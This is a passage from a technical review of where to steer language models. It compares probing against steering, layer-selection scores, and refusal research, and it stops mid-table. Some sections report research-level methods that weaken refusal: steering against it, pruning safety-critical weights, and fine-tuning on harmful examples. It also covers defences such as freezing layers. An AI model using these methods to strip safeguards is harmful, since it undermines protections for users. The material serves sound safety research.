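The same objection applies to steering vectors, since they often push activations to values that no prompt would produce. A successful sweep shows where a behaviour can be controlled, but finding where the computation began requires necessity tests at earlier layers and other token positions.

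### The precedent in fact editing

Researchers who edit facts in language models had already assumed that one should intervene where the information is. They find a fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, adding random noise to the subject of the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original MLP activations a few layers at a time then shows which layers bring the answer back. ROME's developers used average tracing results to choose which MLP layer to edit, and the method rewrites a fact by changing that layer's weights.

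Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success. Adding the tracing result for the same fact and layer raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

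The researchers then looked for conditions where tracing might do better, testing three more editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. An edit can therefore override a fact even at layers where tracing finds little sign of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. If so, a successful edit at a proposed location is no evidence that the location is right, because the edit would probably have worked elsewhere too.

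The result applies less directly to steering refusal. The study tested whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts, but a developer usually picks one layer for all prompts. Tracing results averaged over many prompts might still help with that choice. ROME also changes weights, whereas steering changes activations.

### Steering emotion in multimodal models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering most directly in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. At every layer, they measured how accurately a linear probe identified emotions. They then steered each layer towards an emotion and used a separate classifier to measure how strongly the model's text expressed it. The table numbers layers from 0.

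| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Gap | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a layer by probe accuracy is a mistake. Their headline figure is that steering towards joy in the Qwen model was 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late layers as at the probe's best layer. The underlying results are less dramatic:

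| Layers steered | Change in the probability of joy | 95% confidence interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The figure of 26 compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The ratio between layer 18 alone and layer 27 alone is about 7. Neither ratio means much, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by it can give almost any number. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the effect, and going from one layer to four adds another 0.40. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to position, but about three quarters of the absolute difference comes from steering more layers. A comparison with four late layers would have been fairer.

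The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero. However, a larger sweep gave an effect of 0.194 at that layer and effects near zero from layer 25 onwards, so layer 18 probably does have a larger effect than the last layers.

The evidence that reading and steering depend on different layers is also weaker than the size of the gaps suggests. The researchers decided in advance to require either a correlation below 0.30 between the two curves or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Two layers chosen at random from a 28-layer network are at least five apart about 70 per cent of the time, so noisy peaks will often meet that criterion. The correlations were positive, so layers with better probes did tend to be better for steering.

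In the Qwen model, the probe had reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. The probe's peak at layer 27 was the end of a plateau. An analyst who chose the earliest layer with near-maximum probe accuracy would have picked the best layer for steering.

The paper also calls the best depth for steering an architectural invariant, because it fell between 0.48 and 0.74 in all three models. Three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17 per cent of the time. Steering MiniCPM at four layers had no detectable effect on joy (+0.022), so its best layer may just be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

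### Speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found both agreement and disagreement between probing and steering in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. They wanted to reduce errors for groups of speakers whom speech-recognition models transcribe less accurately. They probed every layer of three models for the speaker's sex, age and accent, then steered activations from the group with more errors towards the group with fewer.

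In Whisper, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy for sex and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The probe peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.64, with the probe peaking at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

These correlations may be unreliable because the benefits were so small. None of 22 follow-up runs reduced word errors by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and in Whisper the supported reductions for sex were under 0.25 points. Ranking layers by such small differences is noisy. A speaker's sex may also have little to do with why a model transcribes a word incorrectly. If so, even a perfect profile for sex would not show where to correct errors.

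The study also shows that a probe close to the steered layer can make an intervention look more successful than it is. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, the researchers steered male speakers' activations along the male-to-female direction that a probe had learned at layer 4. This raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8 to 99.87 per cent. But the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent, and by the last layer the share classified as female was almost the same with steering (40.6 per cent) as without it (39.7 per cent).

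### A readable failure that steering did not fix

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied wrong answers to medical exam questions. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question correctly in at least 60 per cent of its attempts, and asked whether steering could prevent these failures.

The first probe separated overthinking from other wrong answers, but not very well. It was right 71.6 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common class would score 66.7 per cent. The paper's abstract reports the 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy, but its results section gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5 per cent at layer 17.

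Liu tried 29 combinations of directions, layers and strengths on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The interventions still changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, and the same code altered refusals in a control experiment. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points.

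One explanation is that the direction overlaps with the computation needed to answer the question. By Liu's measure, only about 12 per cent of the overthinking direction was specific to that failure, and the rest was shared with a general difference between wrong and right answers. For refusal, the specific share was 99.9 per cent. This is consistent with refusal steering working, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. As Liu points out, the model may also need the overthinking direction to reason correctly.

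Timing may matter more. The probes used the last token of a finished answer. At the end of the prompt, a probe for overthinking scored only 54.4 per cent, against 50 for chance. The later signal may therefore record how the reasoning went, and become readable only after the model has made its mistake. It can still help decide which answers to trust. Using a related probe to withhold the least reliable 40 per cent of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

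The negative result covers fixed linear steering. A small trained network that adjusted each activation differently improved accuracy by 2.8 points.

### The parts of a truth direction that affect the answer

Steering can also fail at a suitable layer because the chosen vector contains the wrong features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a direction for truth at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, next to the layer where Long and colleagues' probes peaked. The model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. Removing the whole direction changed its "True" or "False" answer for 18.1 per cent of statements, so the direction did affect behaviour.

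The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the truth direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12 per cent of the top features in one ranking were also top features in the other.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for alignment changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. The size of the edit does not explain the difference, because the 16 shared features made up only 5.7 per cent of the activation's length, while the 16 features most aligned with the truth direction made up 13.9 per cent and changed fewer answers when removed.

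The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. On statements left out of the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. But influence alone was a poor basis for choosing features, since those that ranked highest for sensitivity changed only about 5 per cent of the answers. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", so removing the shared features biased the model towards answering "False" and did not make it more honest.

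The study covers one layer, so it can't show which layer is best. It does show that a weak effect from steering along a probe's direction isn't enough reason to give up on a layer, because a different direction there may work better.

### Why reading and control separate

Information can stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it. A probe can still read it there, but changing it has no effect. Haim and McNamee (2026) illustrate this in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* with prompts such as "Four months from March is". They shifted the vector for the starting month towards a different month, one layer at a time. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It stopped working in the last third, presumably because attention had already copied the necessary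 information from that token. In those layers, shifting the vector at the final token worked instead.

The same may happen with refusal. If the model uses the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token to produce a refusal at the last prompt token, changes at the instruction token should no longer affect the refusal past some depth, even though a probe there would still detect harm.

Steering at a late layer also leaves few layers to process the change. After the last layer, the model's word scores are Uh, where U is the unembedding matrix, leaving aside a final rescaling. Adding αr to h therefore changes the scores by αUr. If r represents harmfulness, Ur may not favour "Sorry" over "Sure", in which case the change won't make the model refuse. Adding the same vector at layer 12 of 32 leaves 20 layers that can turn a sign of harmfulness into a refusal. But late steering can work well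 when the vector already represents the output, as it did for the months, so there is no general rule to steer in the middle.

Wang and colleagues combined readability and the remaining depth in a formula. If p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and the last layer is N, the expected effect of steering is proportional to

max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, N − L − τ)

Here θ is the accuracy a layer needs before steering can work, and τ is the number of layers that must follow it. The formula predicted that steering would peak at layer 20 in the Qwen model, 16 in Phi-4 and 10 in MiniCPM. The measured peaks were at layers 20, 15 and 19. The formula has two adjustable numbers per model and only one peak to predict, so its success on Qwen and Phi-4 is weak evidence. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative, because the formula missed the peak by nine layers even with that flexibility.

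Later layers can also undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer chosen for its high probe accuracy did not change the model's behaviour. The effect was visible at that layer but faded over the next few. Steering a range of layers carried it through to the output. This may partly explain why four injections worked so much better than one in the emotion experiments.

Finally, a probe may detect something that accompanies the behaviour without controlling it. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) could separate differently worded prompts at layer 1 of a 64-layer language model, but the AUROC for predicting refusal did not exceed 0.95 until layer 31. An analyst with labels only for the wording would have found nothing special about the later layers. Steering at layer 1 along the difference in wording would have been a poor way to control refusal.

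### When geometry is a useful first filter

Layer geometry is most useful for ruling layers out. If refused and answered prompts do not separate at a layer, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and steering with it is unlikely to work. Among the remaining layers, the one where separation first plateaus is a better first guess for where to steer than the one where it peaks, because more of the network is left to act on the change. The analyst can then steer at a few candidate layers, with random directions as controls, and confirm the best one on new prompts.

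Choosing the steering layer by how clearly it reveals a behaviour, instead of testing every layer, can save a lot of computation. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer with the clearest separation achieved a median of 83 per cent of the best layer's improvement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that logit-lens accuracy correlated with the effect of steering.

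Whether a readable direction also controls behaviour can vary even among models that process the same kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues probed Chameleon-7B for a direction that separates text from images. The probe's performance peaked at the same layer where removing the direction did the most damage to spatial reasoning. In the image-understanding part of another model, BAGEL, a similar direction could be read with 73 per cent accuracy, but removing the direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

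Such a filter should work best when the labels record the behaviour itself and the analyst reads and steers at the same token. Refusal in an ordinary chat model can meet both conditions, because the analyst can label prompts by whether the model refused them, then read and steer at the token where its reply begins. Wang and colleagues mention a preliminary safety experiment in which their middle-to-late layers outperformed the probe's best layer, but give no figures.

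Studies of deception rarely meet these conditions. Most of their layer profiles use labels for truth or for an assigned answer, and a layer where truth is easy to read may be a poor place to change a model's decision to lie. Without labels for that decision, even a steering sweep must start from a direction that may represent something else.

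## Choosing a steering layer from geometry

To steer a model, a developer must choose a layer and a strength. Trying every combination is slow, because each trial means generating replies and judging them. A model with 32 layers and nine candidate strengths has 288 combinations, and steering three layers at once allows 4,960 possible sets of layers. Researchers have proposed scores that rank layers before any steering. Computing these scores takes almost no extra computation, because they use activations the developer has already recorded to build the steering vector.

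These scores sometimes rank the layers in opposite orders. Most of the evidence for the scores comes from personality traits and writing styles, not from refusal or deception.

### Broad and narrow optima

Steering is fragile if a slight change in layer, strength or prompt spoils it, or if it works only by making the model less coherent or less capable.

Rank-1 steering means adding a single vector. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. Many neighbouring layers and strengths worked about equally well for some concepts, but for others performance dropped steeply one step away from the best setting.

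A broad optimum can be the better choice even if its peak is lower. Suppose setting A scores 80, and 75 one step away, while setting B scores 90, and 40 one step away. If the effective setting is one step off for half of all prompts, A averages 77.5 and B averages 65. Such mismatches are likely. If activations vary in length by 20 per cent either way, the relative strength of a fixed vector ranges from 0.83 to 1.25 times its intended value. A narrow peak is also more likely to be a fluke, because the neighbouring settings do not score similarly well.

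The range of useful steering strengths can also be narrow. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model constantly talk about the Eiffel Tower, reports that useful strengths lie close to half the length of a layer's typical activation.

Robertson and colleagues also measured sensitivity to the prompt. They combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, giving 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer. They defined granularity as the average cosine between vectors from the same question divided by the average cosine between all the vectors. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the granularity is 2. Different instruction pairs then give fairly similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes between questions, so a single steering vector is a compromise.

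Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower scores at their best settings, with a rank correlation of −0.46 in Gemma 3 27B. They also tended to need more trials to get near those scores, with a correlation of 0.37 in Llama 3.3 70B. Both correlations are moderate and come from only 20 concepts. If the best direction changes between prompts, the best layer might change too. The method in *Where to Steer* (2026) predicts a separate layer for each input.

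### Scores that need no steering

Most of the scores start from pairs of inputs, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i at a given layer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score a layer by adding two terms, discriminability and consistency:

S = D + C

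Discriminability is the Fisher ratio B/(B + W) along v, so it measures how well the two classes separate. Consistency is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector:

C = (1/N) Σ cos(δᵢ, v)

Discriminability does not use the pairing. If both members of a pair concern the same topic, the topic cancels in δᵢ and does not affect v, but it can still add to the scatter within each class and lower D. *TopoSteer* gives this as a reason discriminability can differ from a score based on the differences. Consistency uses only the directions of the differences, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

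Robertson and colleagues instead use prompt-boundary alignment, the average cosine between every two difference vectors at the last prompt token:

A = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over i < j

Alignment, A, is closely related to consistency, C. If all the differences have the same length, A equals (NC² − 1)/(N − 1), which is about C² for large N. In that case, the two measures rank layers identically, and a consistency of 0.6 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.36. Alignment also leaves out the lengths of the differences. It can be high at a layer where the two classes overlap almost completely, or where every pair differs in the same trivial way, such as in wording.

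The rule in Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, selects a set of layers without ranking them. They compute the difference in means at every layer and choose the one with the highest average cosine to the others as a single direction d for the whole model. They then steer at each layer where the two class averages have opposite signs along d:

(μ₊·d)(μ₋·d) < 0

This rule doesn't account for the size of the gap between the class averages, so averages of 0.01 and −0.01 pass while averages of 7 and 3 fail. A component that all activations share can put both averages on the same side of zero without making the classes harder to tell apart. The rule makes more sense for Dang and Ngo's form of steering, which rotates activations about the origin, than for adding a vector.

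TopoSteer scores the cloud formed by the differences themselves. It first rescales each coordinate of the activations to have the same spread. It then connects the points δᵢ with lines so that the total length is as small as possible, which gives a minimum spanning tree. The score is the length of the tree:

L = Σ length(e), summed over the edges e of the tree

This equals the sum of the distances at which separate clusters merge in persistent homology. The method chooses the layers with the longest trees.

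Adding the same vector to every δᵢ moves the whole cloud but leaves the tree unchanged, so L does not depend on the average difference. A layer could score highly even if the steering vector v were zero. The separation between classes affects the score only through the rescaling, where greater separation makes the tree shorter. A few outliers can also lengthen the tree, so the method reports the share of L that comes from the longest edge.

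None of these scores measures how later layers process a change, which helps determine whether steering works. The distance between the best probing layer and the best steering layer in the emotion experiments is one reason to expect mistakes when choosing a layer from these scores.

### One steering vector, two rankings

Two invented layers show how the scores can conflict. Each has four pairs of activations in two dimensions. The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so both layers have the steering vector (4, 0). They differ only in scatter:

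- At layer A, the differences are (5, 1), (5, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1).
- At layer B, they are (7, 3), (7, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3).

Suppose the two members of each pair deviate from their class averages by equal and opposite amounts. Along the steering vector, the deviations are 0.5 at layer A and 1.5 at layer B. The variance between classes is 2² = 4 at both layers, so D is 4/(4 + 0.25) = 0.94 at layer A and 4/(4 + 2.25) = 0.64 at layer B.

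The differences at each layer are the corners of a square, with sides of length 2 at layer A and 6 at layer B. A minimum spanning tree uses three of the sides, so its length is 6 at layer A and 18 at layer B.

| Score | Layer A | Layer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, D | 0.94 | 0.64 | A |
| Consistency, C | 0.96 | 0.62 | A |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.91 | 1.26 | A |
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.18 | A |
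| Opposite signs | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Spanning-tree length | 6 | 18 | B |

Rescaling the coordinates at each layer separately changes the tree lengths to 5.9 and 8.8, so layer B still ranks higher.

*TopoSteer* proves the general version. Multiply the scatter within each class by σ while keeping the class averages and the rescaling fixed. Discriminability becomes

D = B/(B + σ²W)

and falls as σ grows, while the tree length is proportional to σ and rises. The theorem shows that the scores can disagree, but not which one a developer should follow. Intuition favours layer A, where every difference points roughly along the steering vector. Two of the four differences at layer B are mostly perpendicular to it. The case for choosing a longer tree therefore has to come from experiments.

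### Comparisons with random layers

*TopoSteer* compares the scores on six persona tasks, including conscientiousness. Each task uses about 700 pairs to build the vectors and score the layers, and another 100 examples for testing. The models answer questions with "Yes" or "No", and the table shows the average probability, as a percentage, of the answer that matches the trait when one layer is steered. The "Unit length" variant scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

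| Model | Unsteered | Random | D only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The researchers also steered two and three layers at once, which makes 15 combinations of model and number of layers. They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of them and tied in one. However, those figures match the results for the unit-length variant, not the original score, which won in seven, lost in seven and tied in one.

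The large gains came mainly from Qwen 3B, where the unit-length variant with three layers reached 79.7 per cent, against 66.2 for LayerNavigator and 61.6 for random layers. Across the other four models, it beat random choice by only 1.6 percentage points on average, and LayerNavigator beat it by 1.1. Some of the differences are too small to mean much with 100 test examples per task. Steering barely affected Qwen 7B at any selected layer, so a better score could hardly have helped there.

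Discriminability alone, which measures how clearly a layer separates the two classes, did no better than random layers in 10 of the 15 combinations. However, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′, a similar measure of separation along the steering direction, reliably identifies the best layer.

The success of the unit-length variant is also hard to reconcile with the rationale for TopoSteer, which is that the lengths of the differences matter as well as their directions. This variant discards the lengths. It gives high scores to layers where the differences point in many directions, which is nearly the opposite of choosing layers with high alignment.

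The Yes-or-No format may explain part of this conflict. Each pair repeats the same question with a different answer appended, and "Yes" matches the trait for half the questions. Each difference vector therefore contains either +t or −t, where t reflects the difference between the two words. These contributions cancel in the steering vector but split the difference vectors into two groups. The vectors can then point in different directions for a reason unrelated to the trait. Robertson and colleagues used contrasting instructions, which don't create this split. Testing all the scores on both kinds of pair would show how much the format matters.

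A developer can also choose layers by running steering tests. W2S-Multi, which learns from such tests to choose layers for each input, averaged 81.3 per cent across the five models, compared with 78.9 per cent for the original TopoSteer score. The unit-length variant of that score averaged 81.5 per cent, but only because of its advantage on Qwen 3B. The whole W2S-Multi evaluation averaged 15.9 minutes per model, compared with 8.4 for TopoSteer, so avoiding the tests saves little time for models of this size and questions with one-word answers.

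### Guiding a search with alignment

A score is more useful for narrowing a search than for picking the final layer. Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser that chose each new layer and strength based on the results of earlier trials. Each run had 50 trials and nine possible strengths. One version could choose from every layer, and the other could choose only from the 15 layers with the highest alignment.

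Restricting the layers reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, or by 39.8 per cent, to reach 95 per cent of the best result. These averages cover 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the number of trials varied widely between runs in both cases. The final best score changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

This is good evidence that a restricted search needs fewer trials, but weaker evidence that choosing the layers by alignment is the reason. The 15 layers make up more than half of Gemma 2 2B but less than a fifth of Llama 3.3 70B, and any sensible restriction might save trials by excluding the ends of the network. A search over the middle 15 layers, or 15 chosen at random, would show how much alignment contributes. The measurement also compares each run with its own best result, so a run that never finds a good setting can appear to finish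 early. That is unlikely to explain much of the saving, since the final scores were so similar.

The restriction noticeably hurt performance in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. This is probably because the researchers measured alignment at the last prompt token but steered with a vector averaged over the reply. In most of the failures, the layer profile of alignment measured over the reply was largely unrelated to the one measured at the last prompt token. A developer can compare the two profiles before steering and search more layers if they differ.

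### Refusal and depth

Dang and Ngo tested their opposite-sign rule on refusal in eight chat models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped along the chosen direction in the early layers, took opposite signs in the middle layers, and moved closer together again later. The activations were similar in length for both kinds of prompt, and their length grew rapidly in the early layers, levelled off, and then grew sharply near the output.

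Steering only the selected layers changed refusal about as effectively as earlier rotation methods, or more so, and avoided the incoherent output those methods often produced in small models. But Dang and Ngo also changed the rotation to preserve the length of activations, which the earlier methods altered, so the comparison can't show how much the layer rule helped. A fairer test would apply the new rotation to all layers and to random sets of as many layers as the rule selects.

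Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, also studied refusal, using sparse-autoencoder features. Each feature has a decoder vector, which an analyst can add to the activations to steer the model. For each feature, they looked for the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbours.

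Features with closer neighbours usually needed less steering strength, possibly because steering along one feature also pushes the model along similar ones. If two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 2 along the first moves the activation 0.6 along the second. The table gives the rank correlation between closeness and the strength required.

| Model | Relative depth | Correlation | Features that never reached the target |
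|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | None | Output became incoherent |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | −0.22 | 0% |

In both Gemma models, the relationship was weaker at the deepest layer tested, but it did not weaken steadily. In the smaller model, it was stronger at depth 0.85 than at depth 0.77. Part of the decline may come from the limits of the experiment, because many late features failed to reach the target or made the output incoherent. The measure ranks features within a layer, so it does not identify which layer to steer.

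The persona tests include an exception to the usual advice against steering near the end of the network. For conscientiousness in Qwen 3B, the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the 36-layer model, and reached 84.9 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for LayerNavigator, which chose layers 21 to 23.

Later layers may also counteract steering applied at an early layer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the user's question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was answering a question about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability while the steering continued. Such explicit recoveries occurred in 3.8 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's replies and less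 than 1 per cent of those from four smaller models.

McKenzie and colleagues found clearer recoveries when they steered layer 33 of Llama's 80 layers than when they steered layer 50. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process and correct the change. This remains a hypothesis, because they chose layer 33 after seeing that it gave better results.

The model can also detect an off-topic reply by reading its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama the opening of an off-topic reply, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, against about half of the steered model's. The model can therefore restart without its later layers detecting the steering.

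Still, the experiments show that the prompt can change how a model responds to the same intervention. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. The experiments steered models towards irrelevant subjects, so they don't show whether a model would resist steering towards refusal or honesty.

### The cost of stronger steering

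Increasing the steering strength usually changes the behaviour more, up to a point, but can also damage other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this trade-off in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered refusal and six other behaviours, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Raj chose each layer by testing its effect on behaviour. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the two Llama models and Mistral, which have 32 layers each, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. For refusal in Llama 2, Raj chose layer 13, which is inside the band that Li and colleagues proposed as the model's safety layers.

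Raj then looked for the strength with the largest behavioural effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit ε on three benchmarks. If Lₖ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, the rule is

min Lₖ ≥ −ε

The strongest effects permitted at different values of ε show the trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving capability. The final test used new questions and required steering to change behaviour reliably with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

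| Permitted loss | Nonzero settings chosen, out of 56 | Settings that passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the 1-point limit were failures on accuracy, as 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. Statistical uncertainty probably explains some of them. If steering changes the results on 4 per cent of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the confidence interval still extends about 1 point below zero, so an intervention that does no harm on average could fail about as often as it passes.

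The chosen vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But preserving performance on three benchmarks did not protect other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, rose by 6.6 per cent, and stronger steering generally made prediction worse.

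Developers who choose the layer before checking capability may miss a better compromise. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour and measured the effect on the others, keeping the strength proportional to the typical activation length. These side effects were largest near a relative depth of 0.42, averaging 3.6 percentage points. At the six other depths tested, they averaged between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Three of the four models also had their most effective layers around 0.42, so a developer who considers only the target behaviour may choose a layer where steering has larger side effects.

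The results for refusal were also much less convincing in free-form replies than in multiple-choice questions. Another language model rated refusal from 0 to 4 on 24 prompts per model. The average fell from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 when Raj steered against refusal, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when Raj steered towards refusal. In Llama 3.1, seven prompts had to be left out because steering against refusal produced replies that never ended. *TopoSteer* compared layer scores using forced choices between two answers, so even the score that most clearly beat the others may not be a good guide to free-form refusal.

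## Protecting refusal at the layers where it was found

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and even harmless training data can weaken refusal. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data might try to prevent this by protecting the layers where researchers have located refusal. Whether that works is a question about the third sense of "where", survival under further training.

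### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied the idea to individual weights in Llama-2-7B-chat. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much setting that weight to zero would change the loss. They did this for refusals of harmful requests and for ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 3 per cent of the model's weights almost eliminated refusal, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 per cent, down from 58 per cent.

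They then froze the weights most important to safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped only when there was very little training and a large share of the network was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

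### The depth at which refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of protecting layers, on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal rates from over 90 per cent to nearly zero in all six.

A linear probe trained on the original model's activations could still separate harmful from benign prompts in the fine-tuned model, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But its threshold usually failed because fine-tuning had shifted the scores. In 49 of 72 tests, the probe classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly.

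This separability depends little on safety training. The researchers also probed three of the chat models' base models, which had never learned to refuse, and found AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached about 0.84.

To find where refusal could be restored, the researchers patched the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at every token of the prompt and the reply. They defined the transition depth as the shallowest layer where patching restored at least half of the original refusal rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect increased abruptly with depth. Patching layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5 per cent of harmful requests, while patching layer 15 restored it for 77 to 91 per cent.

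The number of refusals restored depended on which prompt the patched activations came from. Activations that the original model had computed for a harmless prompt restored at most 10 per cent of refusals, while those for a different harmful prompt restored about half in the middle layers.

The recovery depth shows how late the damage to refusal could be, but it doesn't identify the layer that computes refusal. Patching layer 15 with clean activations removes the effects of any damage in layers 0 to 15. If the model then refuses, its later layers must still be able to produce a refusal from clean activations, even though fine-tuning changed them too. The damage that matters is therefore at or before layer 15, so the layers up to that point look like the ones to freeze.

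### Freezing every layer up to the recovery depth

Lee and colleagues froze these layers in each model and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. The table gives percentages as ranges over three training runs. A safety classifier judged whether replies were unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after training with layers frozen | Unsafe replies, nothing frozen | Unsafe replies, layers frozen |
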